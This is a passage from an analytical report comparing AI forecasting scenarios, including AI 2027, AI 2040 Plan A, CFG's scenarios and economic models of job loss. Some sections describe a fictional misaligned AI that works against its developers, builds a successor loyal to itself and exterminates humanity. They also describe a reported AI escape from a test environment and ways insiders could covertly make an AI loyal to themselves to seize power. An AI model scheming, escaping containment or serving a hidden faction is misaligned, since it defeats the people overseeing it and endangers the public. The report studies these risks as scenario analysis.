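They also argue that long tasks draw repeatedly on the same few skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that has these skills can progress from one-year tasks to two-year tasks more easily than from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks. Lifland tried to estimate this effect by comparing the difficulty of tasks of different lengths, without looking at what his answers implied. His comparison of hours with weeks implied that each doubling takes 7% less effort than the last, and his comparison of weeks with years implied 30%. If those rates applied from the start of the simplified calculation, the upper limit would be 64 months at 7% or 15 months at 30%. Lifland doesn't consider his guesses strong evidence, and the wide gap between these limits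 supports that view.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* offers some support from practice. It argues that AI is already well into the faster curve on software tasks whose results are easy to check, because AI can keep finding and fixing its own mistakes. Poor judgement and unnoticed errors still limit it on many other tasks, so the argument supports a scenario about programmers better than one about judges or nurses.

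titotal had also run the model backwards and found that it implied a far larger boost from AI to AI research since 2022 than Jurkovic himself had estimated. The cause was largely a programming error. Suppose AI multiplies the speed of research by 1.1 today and by 8.5 once the superhuman coder exists. Halfway there, the forecasters meant the multiplier to be 1.87, but their code made it 3.06. Correcting this moved the median by about nine months. All the corrections together, including those that another critic, Peter Johnson, had prompted, moved Lifland's median on the simpler method from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

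### The revised model

In December 2025, AI Futures (2025) replaced the model with a new one that forecasts the full automation of coding three to five years later. The forecast date for the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031 when every input was set to its median and both models used the faster curve.

About two of those five years came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before it can do all the coding. Slower growth in computing power and staff added about a year, and so did recognising that experiments need computing power as well as researchers. Changes to other inputs added the remaining year. Only about seven months of the whole shift came from METR's 80% horizon growing more slowly than the forecasters had assumed. AI Futures acknowledges that better modelling changed its views more than new evidence did.

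The update also includes a sensitivity test by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027. He replaced the faster curve with a plain exponential and kept his other inputs fixed, which delayed the forecast for full automation of coding by five years, to 2034. When he also shortened the doubling time to about four months, the forecast became 2030. He doubts that the other inputs should stay fixed, since the horizon needed to replace programmers may mean something different on a different curve. Even so, the test is more useful to a scenario author than any single date from the model, because it shows which assumption to defend.

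### The trend in 2026

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives three doubling times for the 50% horizon, depending on where the trend starts. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives one doubling time for METR's 80% horizon. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, gives a range. The last column shows the result of the simplified exponential calculation for each doubling time.

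| Reading | Doubling time | From 15 minutes to a one-month task |
|---|---|---|
| METR, since 2019 | 196 days | 60 months |
| METR, since 2023 | 131 days | 40 months |
| METR, since 2024 | 89 days | 27 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | 4.2 months | 39 months |
| AI Futures | 4 to 4.5 months | 38 to 42 months |

Changing the starting year alone moves the date by almost three years. Progress has clearly been faster since 2024, but the speedup doesn't show that doublings will keep getting shorter. Kokotajlo points out that progress on other benchmarks sped up at the same time, including ones that nobody expects to follow the faster curve. He thinks a more likely cause is that companies began spending much more on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. They can't keep increasing that spending at the same rate once it makes up most of the cost of training.

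More data may not settle this dispute, because the measurements are becoming unreliable for the most capable models. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warns that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours at 50% success. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) had also corrected an error that inflated recent models' time horizons, lowering some by as much as 20%.

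That matters because the two curves start out close together. In the simplified calculation, the exponential curve reaches 95 minutes after a year and the faster curve 115, a gap about as large as METR's correction. After two years they reach 10 hours and 38 hours, which would be easy to tell apart if horizons that long could be measured reliably. But METR's limit applies to the 50% horizon, and in its 2025 data the 80% horizon was about five times shorter, so the limit corresponds to roughly 3 hours at 80%. The faster curve reaches that limit in month 14 and the exponential in month 17, before they have clearly separated. Kokotajlo worried in December 2025 that METR would stop measuring horizons by 2027, leaving nobody able to tell steady growth from the start of a leap. He would rather extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers' work, but nobody had measured that regularly.

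### What a fast date does not settle

Even if the fast forecasters are right and AI takes over all coding at a leading company next year, the rest of the scenario may not follow. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that superhuman coding is only one of many things the scenario requires, and that the forecast shows at most that such coding could arrive in 2027, not that it will. He is right on the first point, and AI Futures' own estimates support him. Lifland gives a 30% chance that superintelligence follows within a year of fully automated coding and a 60% chance within three years. That leaves a 40% chance that it takes longer or never arrives.

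The wait depends on whether research gets harder faster than AI gets better at it. In the new model's median case, improvements in AI's research judgement alone would not set off an accelerating loop, because each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last. In 38% of the simulations, each doubling takes less time than the last. So an author can accept an early date for automated coding and still choose between a sudden leap and years of rapid but ordinary progress.

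Even if highly capable AI arrives soon, outsiders could see much or little of the change. Sarma and colleagues describe a case in which capability advances rapidly inside a laboratory while the economy hardly changes. Employment figures would look reassuring throughout, and a government that waited for them to worsen would get no warning. If companies instead deployed each modest improvement quickly, the public would feel the effects early, and institutions would have reason to act before the most capable systems existed.

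AI 2027 has two endings. They share the same early history, including the arrival of automated coding, but differ in whether the people in charge then slow down. AI replaces humanity in only one of them.

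## Assuming whether AI stays under control, and whose

In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a fictional American company called OpenBrain has a new system, Agent-4, that does AI research better than any person. By October 2027 the company's safety team has circumstantial evidence that Agent-4 is working against it, while a Chinese rival, DeepCent, is only two months behind. A committee of ten company leaders and government officials must decide whether OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4. In one branch the committee votes 6–4 to continue, and humanity is extinct by the end of 2030. In the other it votes 6–4 to slow down, and people later settle the solar system.

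If two members changed their minds, the scenario would take the other branch, but each vote leads to its ending only because the authors also settled several other facts.

### What else had to be true in AI 2027

Agent-4 is misaligned in both branches, and the branches remain similar in many ways after the vote. In both, the United States and China fill special economic zones with robot factories, build new weapons, and then sign a treaty under which both replace their AI with a jointly designed successor. The accounts of the economy in 2028 are almost word for word the same, so people couldn't tell from their income that year which ending was coming. People lose their jobs, but AI in government manages the change so well that they are happy about it, while output and tax revenue soar.

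The two endings differ in whom the AI serves. After the vote to continue, Agent-4 designs a successor that protects Agent-4's interests, and the treaty is a bargain between misaligned American and Chinese systems. Their joint successor kills nearly everyone with biological weapons once people get in its way. After the vote to slow down, OpenBrain stops the copies of Agent-4 from communicating freely, brings in several dozen outside researchers and questions the copies separately. The copies contradict one another, so the company shuts Agent-4 down and builds a replacement whose reasoning people can read.

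For the slowdown to end well, the authors also had to assume that:

- the investigators find proof, although a footnote concedes that such scheming could very plausibly go unnoticed;
- alignment takes months, so that OpenBrain has an aligned model by January 2028 and an aligned superintelligence by April;
- caution doesn't cost OpenBrain the race, because the US President shuts down the AI projects of five rival companies and sells most of their chips to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%;
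- China doesn't go to war, and its own misaligned AI betrays it;
- nobody on the committee uses the AI to take power before the 2028 election.

The timetable for alignment is the weakest of these assumptions. The authors wrote that the ending makes "optimistic technical alignment assumptions". In a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo asked, "You think you can do all this in three months?" He guessed that it would take more than a year.

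How much the vote matters depends on that assumption. Suppose continuing always ends in loss of control to AI, as it does in the story. If researchers have an 80% chance of solving alignment in the time a slowdown gives them, voting to slow down cuts the risk from 100% to 20%. If they have a 10% chance, the same vote only cuts it to 90%. If Agent-4 had been aligned all along, a vote to continue would not have led to loss of control. Many people in the industry expect something like that. Kokotajlo and colleagues gathered from conversations with staff at the leading companies that most don't think they will need to slow down at all.

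| Vote | Is the most capable AI aligned? | Does the committee give up its power? | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | No | Makes no difference | Loss of control to AI |
| Slow down | No | Makes no difference | Loss of control to AI, somewhat later |
| Either | Yes | No | Concentrated human control |
| Either | Yes | Yes | Adaptation |

The slowdown story ends before it reaches an answer in the third column. The enlarged committee of five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials controls an AI that could overpower any opponent, but allows a mostly fair election to go ahead. According to an appendix, this can't last, and the committee will either surrender its power to democratic institutions or use the AI to end democracy. The authors find both plausible. Later summaries left out the first possibility. Scott Alexander, one of the authors, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing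 Plan A* (2026) that AI 2027 portrayed the likely outcome as "oligarchy or extinction".

The authors also used a different method for each ending. They wrote the race ending first, by repeatedly asking what would happen next. Then they returned to the vote and looked for the most likely way for humans to stay in control, so the second ending works backwards from an outcome, like Kahn's goal-seeking scenarios.

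A later variant, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), puts two American rivals only a month behind OpenBrain and also changes what OpenBrain does after it learns that Agent-4 is misaligned. Both changes are reasonable, but isolating the effect of competition on the ending would require a version with only the first.

### What AI 2040 needs for its better ending

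In July 2026, largely the same team published the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. It is a recommendation rather than a prediction or, in the terms used earlier, a plan written as a scenario. Thomas Larsen of the Project said in Axios' *First look* (2026) that the team wants the development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

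AI 2040 also has a shared beginning with several ways on. In the 2028 US election, as the company blog SmarterX summarises it, candidates converge on five plans:

- Plan A, a verified international slowdown;
- Plan B, a US-led coalition against China;
- Plan C, strong safety rules that use up the American lead;
- Plan D, a race with light rules;
- Plan S, a global moratorium.

The main story follows Plan A. The two governments trace the world's AI chips and move them into data centres that both can inspect. They raise a shared limit on capability step by step and stop in the mid-2030s, when AI is about as able as the best human experts. Huge numbers of copies of that AI work on alignment inside secure data centres. Around 2040, once people are very sure the AI is aligned, development continues to superintelligence.

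| Assumption | Reason the authors give | If it is false |
|---|---|---|
| American leaders choose well | None; the story stipulates it | The race continues |
| China agrees | It is behind, so an enforced tie helps it, and it shares the fear of losing control | The race continues, or the countries go to war |
| Inspectors can trace 98.5% of existing chips | Most are in enormous data centres, and sales records lead to the rest | A secret project has more to work with |
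| A secret project would need over a decade | Their calculation for the hidden 1.5% | A cheat builds superintelligence first |
| Expert-level AI stays contained and does honest research | Guarded data centres, readable reasoning, and monitoring by AI from other companies and countries | People lose control before superintelligence |
| The deal outlasts the research | Each side can destroy the other's new data centres if it collapses | The race resumes with many more chips |

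Alexander acknowledges the stipulation in the first row. America is wise by "narrative fiat", while every other country has to behave believably. That is a fair way to write a plan, but it makes the good ending a poor guide to what to expect. 80,000 Hours reports that the authors put the chance of anything like Plan A happening at 5% to 20%, and Kokotajlo thinks that even then there would be a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe. Together these figures give a 4% to 17% chance that governments adopt the plan and avoid catastrophe.

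The most serious technical objection is that more efficient algorithms could make inspecting large data centres largely ineffective. In the discussion below AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader argues that researchers may find and publish a method so efficient that superhuman AI can run on modest hardware.

A rough calculation shows how a secret algorithm could undermine the plan. If research speed is proportional to computing power, and a country using all its chips would need three months for the last stretch to superintelligence, a secret project with 1.5% of those chips would need 200 months, or almost 17 years. The deal would have time to work. But if the project found an algorithm that needed a tenth of the computing power, and nobody else knew about it, the project would need only 20 months. To gain as much by hiding chips, the country would have to conceal 15% of them instead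 of 1.5%. Inspectors could well notice that many, but an algorithm takes up no space and uses no electricity until somebody runs it.

The AI Futures Project replied that Plan A does try to slow algorithmic progress. In the scenario, most improvement comes from larger training runs, which inspectors can see. But the plan also requires the companies to publish their research, so a secret project can use every public advance. The reader would prefer to restrict publication. Another participant in the discussion objected that if inspectors from both governments learn of an extremely efficient algorithm, each government can run it in secret, and the deal holds only if both are too afraid of misaligned AI to try. A third proposal is to let algorithms improve but heavily restrict the supply of chips, which its proponent thinks could by itself gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. All of these versions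 would fail if someone found a method that works on ordinary computers.

Containment is uncertain too. Kokotajlo himself cites a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI broke out of a test environment and hacked another company. Under Plan A, safeguards would be far stronger and AI developers would no longer have to hurry, but the AI they had to contain would also be far more capable. As for honest research, one of the plan's authors concedes in a discussion of *AI 2040* that making AI philosophically competent may be very difficult. The hope is that people would make progress during the many years they would have with roughly human-level systems.

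Another reader, commenting on AI Futures Project's announcement, objects that no branch of AI 2040 has the US government take over the AI companies, although it has the legal means and many voters would applaud. In AI 2027 the President uses one of those means, the Defense Production Act, to merge the American projects. Leaving a takeover out of AI 2040 is a structural assumption that matters because Plan A relies on many companies in many countries having comparable AI. US government ownership of all the American companies would bring the scenario much closer to concentrated human control.

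A reader of Astral Codex Ten wanted more discussion of a world in which AI's self-improvement stalls. Alexander had written that if AI is on course to produce only a few impressive inventions in the 2040s, he is wrong about everything and the plan hardly matters. But in that world, a slowdown would delay useful inventions with no benefit. The reader adds that people could gradually lose power through ordinary competition, without any superintelligence.

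### How the Plateau scenario forks

*The future of AI* (2025), from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), also covers slower futures. Its scenarios combine two variables. Progress is either fast, because AI automates AI research, or gradual, and development is either centralised under one dominant actor or decentralised among several. There are five scenarios, each with two endings. The variables allow only four combinations, so at least two scenarios share one and must differ in degree or in something else. CFG acknowledges that the two dimensions are "not precisely defined" and that each scenario's position is approximate.

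"Plateau" describes a gradual, decentralised future. It assumes that AI capability reaches a hard limit once companies have used up the good data, that AI agents can't reliably handle long tasks, that businesses take years to adopt AI, and that investors lose interest. By early 2027 the leading company, the fictional FrontierAI, is relying on one last training run with five times the computing power of any public model.

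In the ending called "A bright winter", the run brings only modest gains. AI shares crash, but cheap and open models become everyday tools, and people have time to adapt. Cybercrime rises, but large firms and essential services already have strong AI-assisted defences.

In "Decentralised mayhem", the run succeeds. Four months later another company, OmniAI, matches the result and publishes its model's weights, the trained numbers that let anyone run and modify it. In December 2027, a research collective breaks the safeguards against malicious changes. Hackers then automate their attacks, and ransomware overwhelms retailers, logistics networks and town governments. OmniAI can't withdraw the weights it has published.

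The second ending drops the assumption of a plateau. FrontierAI's new system works reliably over long periods, which contradicts the assumption about agents and exceeds the supposed ceiling. The pair therefore doesn't show that a plateau can lead to either resilience or disorder. The quality of the defences also differs between the endings, so the pair covers only two of the four combinations of plateau or no plateau with good or poor defences.

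| | Defences are ready | Defences are not ready |
|---|---|---|
| The training run fails | "A bright winter" | Not written |
| The training run succeeds | Not written | "Decentralised mayhem" |

The missing stories would be more informative than another pair of extremes. If towns with good defences survived the successful run, a mayor would know what to spend money on. If criminals could do similar damage with the weaker models of the failed run, towns could not rely on a plateau to protect them.

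Even the mayhem is a form of adaptation, not breakdown as this report defines it, because institutions change enough to keep working. By mid-2029 the EU has a cyber police force, NATO runs a round-the-clock coordination centre, large powers have banned the open publication of the biggest models, and businesses pay for defensive AI. However, trust is low and life is more expensive.

In "Big AI", CFG's centralised counterpart, a few firms control capable AI agents. In one of its endings, "Silicon blackmail", not even governments can challenge these firms. A reader who compares the two grim endings might conclude that people will be ruined either way and can choose only who does it.

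### Is it a choice between chaos and tyranny?

That conclusion is a common one in arguments about AI. If powerful AI spreads, somebody will use it to wreck society, and if it doesn't, the few who have it will rule everyone else. The argument needs all of these premises:

1. Some AI will let a small group do enough damage to break a society's institutions.
2. If many people have such AI, some of them will use it that way.
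3. Defenders with equally good AI can't stop them.
4. Keeping the AI from spreading means leaving it with a few people.
5. Those few could use it to take power permanently, and sooner or later they would.
6. No arrangement lets a few people hold the AI while others can check and remove them.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known case about dangerous technology spreading in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which is about inventions in general. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. So far, the balls have been either useful or a mix of helpful and harmful. A black ball would be an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large organisations, but Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one at home from ordinary materials.

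His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, devastation will become extremely likely at some point unless the world leaves its present condition, in which police can't reliably prevent crimes, states can't reliably solve global problems together, and people's motives vary widely. He considers remedies including constant surveillance and effective global government, but recognises that these could bring oppression.

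The risk from a dangerous AI capability depends on the quality of the defences as much as on the number of people who have it, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a million people have an AI that could help them cause a catastrophe, and each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of trying. If every attempt succeeds, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is 63%. With ten users, it is 0.001%. If defences independently stop each attempt with a probability of 99%, the chance with a million users falls to 1% a year, or 39% over fifty years. If they stop all but one in 10,000 attempts, the chance over fifty years is 0.5%.

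Concentrating control of the AI can be just as dangerous. If a single group controls it and has a 1% chance each year of seizing power permanently, the chance that it does so within fifty years is also 39%.

An appendix by Kokotajlo and colleagues explains how a group could use AI to take power. Would-be dictators have always needed soldiers and officials who obey, and those people can refuse. Once AI-controlled drones and robots are stronger than the human army, power belongs to whoever commands the AI. A leader could also replace subordinates with loyal AI, deny rivals access to the best political advice, or give them advice that secretly works against them. After the takeover, the ruler would hardly need human supporters, so fewer people could turn against him.

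Someone could gain that command in two ways. A few insiders could secretly train the AI to be loyal to them and have it build successors with the same loyalty. Or a president or chief executive could use a formal position at the top of the chain of command. The second can turn into the first if a chief executive orders the AI to make the next generation secretly obedient to him, which the authors think would probably be legal.

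### Does attack beat defence?

The balance between attack and defence depends on the kind of attack, but the dilemma treats AI as one capability. Kokotajlo considers misuse by weak actors mostly manageable and singles out biological weapons as the case where attack may win. On his and his colleagues' reading of an older theoretical paper, better AI will eventually favour the defender against cyberattacks. In their slowdown ending, strong security deadlocks the two countries for a time, but OpenBrain later gains the upper hand as its AI pulls ahead.

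One reason for the difference is how quickly protection can be delivered. A company that finds a flaw in its software can send the repair to millions of machines in a day, and AI can look for flaws before criminals do. Protection against a new virus has to go through laboratories, factories and clinics, and people can fall ill in the meantime. Even a software repair doesn't work until the defender installs it. CFG's small firms and town governments could protect themselves, but they suffer because they don't do so in time.

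A scenario in which widely distributed AI causes social breakdown should therefore name the attack and explain why the defence fails. If the attack is an engineered pandemic, that is a reason to restrict AI that can design pathogens, but not yet a reason to restrict AI that writes software. If one general system can do both, a developer that hasn't published the weights may be able to limit its use for designing pathogens.

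### Is there nothing in between?

The terms "spread out" and "concentrated" can refer to several separate things: who can use the AI, who can change it, who makes its rules, and who can dismiss the people who make them. Millions of people could use a system that only one company can modify, under rules that a parliament sets and inspectors enforce. CFG's second variable counts developers, so it can't distinguish that company from one that answers to nobody.

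Kokotajlo and colleagues list several safeguards of this in-between kind. Developers could train AI to obey the law instead of a person, test whether military systems would help with a coup, and forbid AI from helping anyone secretly change its successors' goals. They could also give broad groups access to the same political advice and run the most powerful capabilities only while many people watch. In the slowdown ending, every committee member can read the others' conversations with the AI. That stops one member from plotting alone, but it doesn't protect the public from the committee as a whole.

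Plan A is a larger attempt, in which several companies in several countries would have comparable AI. Each country would regulate its own companies, with no world regulator, and every government could verify what the others were doing. Outsiders could see which values a company was training into its systems. If the plan worked, it would disprove the claim that nothing lies between the extremes. But it isn't equally accountable to everyone. Alexander describes the countries other than the United States and China as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting" observers.

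In the longer version of *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo explains why nuclear weapons are a weak precedent for a few people controlling superintelligence while still answering to others. A president can't easily use a nuclear arsenal to become a dictator at home, but superintelligence would be useful in every kind of struggle, including one against a court or a rival party. Any arrangement meant to restrain the people who control it would have to work even if they used it to resist.

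Plan A would also have to last. Alexander notes that the nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years, while the START treaties between the United States and Russia held for decades before the last one expired in 2026. If Plan A had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 60% chance of surviving for ten years. If the yearly risk were 15%, its chance of surviving that long would be only 20%. The dilemma therefore remains in a weaker form, in which accountable arrangements are possible but people may not be able to keep one going for as long as they need it.

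Plan A takes that danger seriously enough to end human control of the arrangement. Around 2040, once people are very sure that the AI is aligned, they give it the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, so that no leader can use them in a coup. Elected politicians and party leaders still make everyday policy. This would be adaptation if people could later take the final say back, and loss of control to AI on those matters if they couldn't, even if the AI never did anything that people regretted.

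## Assuming who keeps work and income

A society that keeps AI under control can still break down if most people lose their income. Two works from 2026 describe nearly the same damage to the American job market. In the first, unemployment is 10.2% and the labour share (the part of national income paid for work) is 46%. In the most extreme case in the second, the figures are 11.9% and 45%. But the first ends in a spreading financial crisis, while in the second the economy is almost a third larger than it would have been without AI.

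The first work is *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), a fictional memo dated June 2028 from the market research firm Citrini Research. The firm's founder, James van Geelen, wrote it with the AI entrepreneur Alap Shah, and they call it a scenario, not a prediction. The second is a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, part of the company that makes the AI model Claude. Citadel Securities, a trading firm, published a widely reported rebuttal of the memo. All three publishers have money at stake in AI or in the markets, so their arguments deserve more weight than their reputations.

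### How the memo gets to 10.2%

The memo's story has six steps:

1. AI lets companies manage with fewer office workers. They cut staff and spend part of the savings on more AI.
2. Their suppliers lose revenue. When customers lay off 15% of their staff, they cancel 15% of their licences from the software company ServiceNow, which then lays off 15% of its own.
3. AI agents that shop on people's behalf compare every price, so travel sites, insurers, estate agents and card companies lose their margins.
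4. Laid-off professionals spend less and take worse jobs, which pushes down wages there too. A product manager who earned $180,000 ends up driving for Uber for $45,000.
5. Sales fall fast, because the top 10% of earners do more than half of all consumer spending. Companies protect their profits by buying more AI and cutting more staff, and by the second quarter of 2027 the country is in recession.
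6. Software companies default on their loans, the losses reach life insurers, and markets crash in November 2027. Investors then start to doubt $13 trillion of home mortgages.

In Citrini Research's scenario, the S&P 500 has fallen 38% from its peak by June 2028, federal revenue is 12% below its projected level, and two bills that would send money to households are stuck in Congress. But Citrini Research writes that "repricing is not the same as collapse", and this is not yet breakdown as defined earlier. About nine in ten people in the labour force have jobs, and mortgage delinquencies are well below their 2008 level.

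### Why companies would keep cutting

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), a theoretical paper, explains why companies might destroy their own customers' incomes by automating, even if they could all see the resulting slump coming. A company that automates keeps the whole saving but bears only a small part of the lost sales.

Suppose ten equal companies sell to one another's workers. One of them replaces a $100 worker with $60 of AI and saves $40. The worker then spends $70 less, spread evenly over the ten companies. If lost sales count as lost profit, the company that automated loses $7 but still gains $33 overall, while the other nine lose $63 in total. If all ten do the same, each saves $40, loses $70 and ends up $30 worse off. A company that refuses while the others go ahead does even worse, because it loses $63 and saves nothing.

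The paper's remedy is a tax on automation equal to the harm done to other companies, which would be $63 here. With that tax, automating would leave the company $30 worse off, so it would keep the worker. However, the example leaves out any spending by the people who receive the $60 paid for AI. If they spent $30 of it at the ten companies, the collective loss would disappear.

### How strong is the loop?

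Citrini Research describes the result as a feedback loop with "no natural brake". But a reinforcing feedback can fade. Suppose AI directly puts 3% of the labour force out of work, and each lost job destroys $k$ further jobs by reducing spending. The total loss, in percentage points, is

$$3\,(1 + k + k^2 + \dots) = \frac{3}{1-k} \quad \text{if } k < 1.$$

If $k$ is 0.5, the total is 6 points. If $k$ is 0.8, it is 15, and if $k$ is 1 or more, it has no limit. US unemployment was 4.28% when the memo appeared, so a loop that weakens by half each round would raise it to about 10.3%. The memo's headline figure therefore doesn't require an unstoppable spiral, but its warning about what comes next does, and the memo doesn't estimate $k$. Unemployment could also keep rising because AI keeps improving, but that would follow from the assumption about capability, not from the loop.

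*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen, 2026) models the same loop with equations and finds three possible outcomes: new kinds of work absorb the displaced workers, the labour share of income falls to a lower stable level, or it falls towards zero unless the government steps in. The outcome depends on how fast AI improves, how fast companies adopt it and how fast new work appears. These are useful questions to ask about any spiral. However, the paper's threshold between the last two outcomes is not reliable, because lost demand slows the fall in the labour share in the proof but speeds it up everywhere else in the paper.

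The memo also assumes that the top 20% of earners do 65% of US consumer spending. Chen shows that this figure is uncertain, with estimates running from 47% to 65% and about 59% in the middle.

### The market reaction and the rebuttals

Allwork.Space's *10% Unemployment by 2028?* (2026) attributed one of the sharpest sell-offs in software shares since the previous autumn to the memo. The memo's effect is hard to isolate. Five days before it came out, Flight (2026) wrote in *Infl-AI-tion Risks* that fears of AI disruption were dominating markets. Brady (2026) reported that European shares were falling as new US tariffs took effect.

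Frank Flight, a strategist at Citadel Securities, also wrote the firm's reply to the memo. Citadel Securities (2026) pointed out that job postings for software engineers were up 11% from a year earlier and that daily use of AI at work looked stable. Both facts are evidence against a crisis already under way in February 2026, but they don't rule one out for 2028.

The reply also has an argument from national accounting. Somebody either buys what an economy produces or keeps it in stock, so measured output can't rise while total spending on it collapses. This is a fair criticism of "Ghost GDP", the memo's name for output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates. It doesn't rule out the recession that follows in the memo, because the accounts balance once output falls along with spending.

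More important is the claim that other spending can replace what workers no longer buy. Owners spend less of each extra dollar than workers do, but they don't spend nothing, and they can also invest. An illustration with invented numbers shows how much is needed. Output is 100, and 12 moves from wages to profits. Workers spend 0.9 of their income and owners 0.4, so consumption changes by

$$12 \times 0.4 - 12 \times 0.9 = -6.$$

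| What else happens | Consumption | Investment | Total demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −6 | 0 | −6 |
| Companies invest 6 more | −6 | +6 | 0 |
| The government moves 12 from owners to workers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Companies invest 10 more | −6 | +10 | +4 |

The shift from wages to profits is the same in all four rows. In the first row, companies can't sell everything they make and lay off workers. In the last, buyers want more than the economy can produce, so prices rise.

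Citrini Research anticipated the point about investment. In its memo, a typical company cuts its payroll from $100 million to $70 million and raises its AI spending from $5 million to $20 million. The company's total spending falls from $105 million to $90 million, and Citrini concludes that AI companies flourish while demand shrinks. But whether demand shrinks depends on what AI companies do with their extra $15 million and what owners do with the $15 million the company saves.

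In the memo, the big cloud companies invest $150 billion to $200 billion a quarter in data centres, or $600 billion to $800 billion a year. Citadel Securities put AI investment at $650 billion a year in early 2026, so little of the memo's investment is additional, and only additional investment fills the gap. Companies whose AI revenue had quadrupled would presumably want to build much more, unless they couldn't get the equipment. A major maker of power turbines is sold out until 2040 in the memo, which hints at such a shortage, but the memo doesn't use this to explain the slump.

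A central bank can help replace lost spending by cutting interest rates, which makes investment cheaper. Citrini Research objects, correctly, that rate cuts can't make human intelligence scarce again, but they don't have to do that to replace spending.

Citadel Securities overstates what a lasting slump would need. It lists faster adoption, near-total replacement of labour, no fiscal response, hardly any new investment and unlimited computing power. But in the illustration, a gap opens after 12% of output has changed hands, when most of the workforce could still have jobs. The firm also expects democracies to respond with new policies before the worst happens. That may be right, but it is an assumption, just as the memo assumes that Congress will be deadlocked.

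Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, also names the economist Tyler Cowen and the Financial Times columnist Robert Armstrong as critics of the memo. Armstrong later featured an argument that partly supports the memo, based on the "Engels' pause" in Britain in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, when output per person grew while wages stagnated. The episode shows that workers can miss out on growth for decades, as they do in the memo. But the British economy kept growing throughout, so it is poor evidence that stagnant wages make demand collapse.

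### One model, three sets of inputs

In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a paper from the Anthropic Institute, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) run the same equations with three sets of inputs, which they call modest, substantial and extreme change. They assign no probabilities to any of the three.

In the model, output comes from a great many tasks, such as reviewing a contract. AI affects only "cognitive" occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ 62% of US workers. The calculation then goes as follows:

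1. Multiply the share of all tasks that AI can affect by the share of cases in which people actually use it. In the substantial scenario, 30% times 40% gives 12% of all work.
2. Divide that work into two parts. Where AI *augments* a worker, the worker does the task faster and keeps it. Where AI *automates* a task, the pay for it goes to the owners of machines and software.
3. Add the new tasks that AI creates for people.
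4. Work out how much cheaper production becomes, and how much capital companies add in response.
5. Lay off the cognitive workers whom employers no longer want at the going wage. That wage adjusts slowly, closing about half the gap to its new level in a year. The laid-off workers look for jobs, mostly in other occupations, where they are at a disadvantage.

The gain in productivity is roughly the labour share times the share of work done with AI times the gain on each task. In the substantial scenario, this is 0.6 × 0.12 × 0.45, or about 3%. (The 0.45 is a logarithm, equivalent to a task yielding 57% more.) GDP rises by more than 3% because companies also add machines and computers.

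| Input for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Cases in which people use it | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain per task | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that automates | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| Effectiveness of a job search outside one's own group of occupations, compared with inside it | 17% | 8% | 4% |
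| Share of their missing jobs that growing occupations advertise each month | 10% | 25% | 50% |

The first five inputs compound. AI does 4% of all work in the modest scenario and 30% in the extreme one. After subtracting new tasks, the share of work that passes from people to machines differs even more in relative terms, at 1% in the modest scenario and 27% in the extreme one. The starting values for mid-2026 are measured, with AI's reach at 14% of tasks and its use at 10% of cases, but the values for 2030 are assumptions.

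| Result in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labour share (60% today) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
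| Income from capital, compared with no AI | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |

In the extreme scenario, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. The economy is a third larger than it would have been without AI, but workers receive 45% of total income instead of about 60%. Total income from work is therefore almost the same as it would have been without AI, and owners of capital receive nearly all of the gain.

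The Institute also surveyed 10,980 US adults and fed their answers into the model. The median results were close to the substantial scenario, but respondents disagreed widely about the inputs. About 30% expected AI to save no time on tasks suited to it, while 49% expected it to at least halve the time they take.

### Inputs that reverse the result for workers

Korinek and colleagues also test different values for two inputs that are the same in all three scenarios. The first is how readily the economy supplies more capital when its return rises. If companies can easily add machines and data centres, competition holds down the price of using them and workers share in the gain. If they can't, owners collect the gain through higher returns. In the extreme scenario, with equally capable AI, average wages end up 30% higher than they would be without AI if capital is unlimited at the usual return,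 but 9% lower if capital is hard to add.

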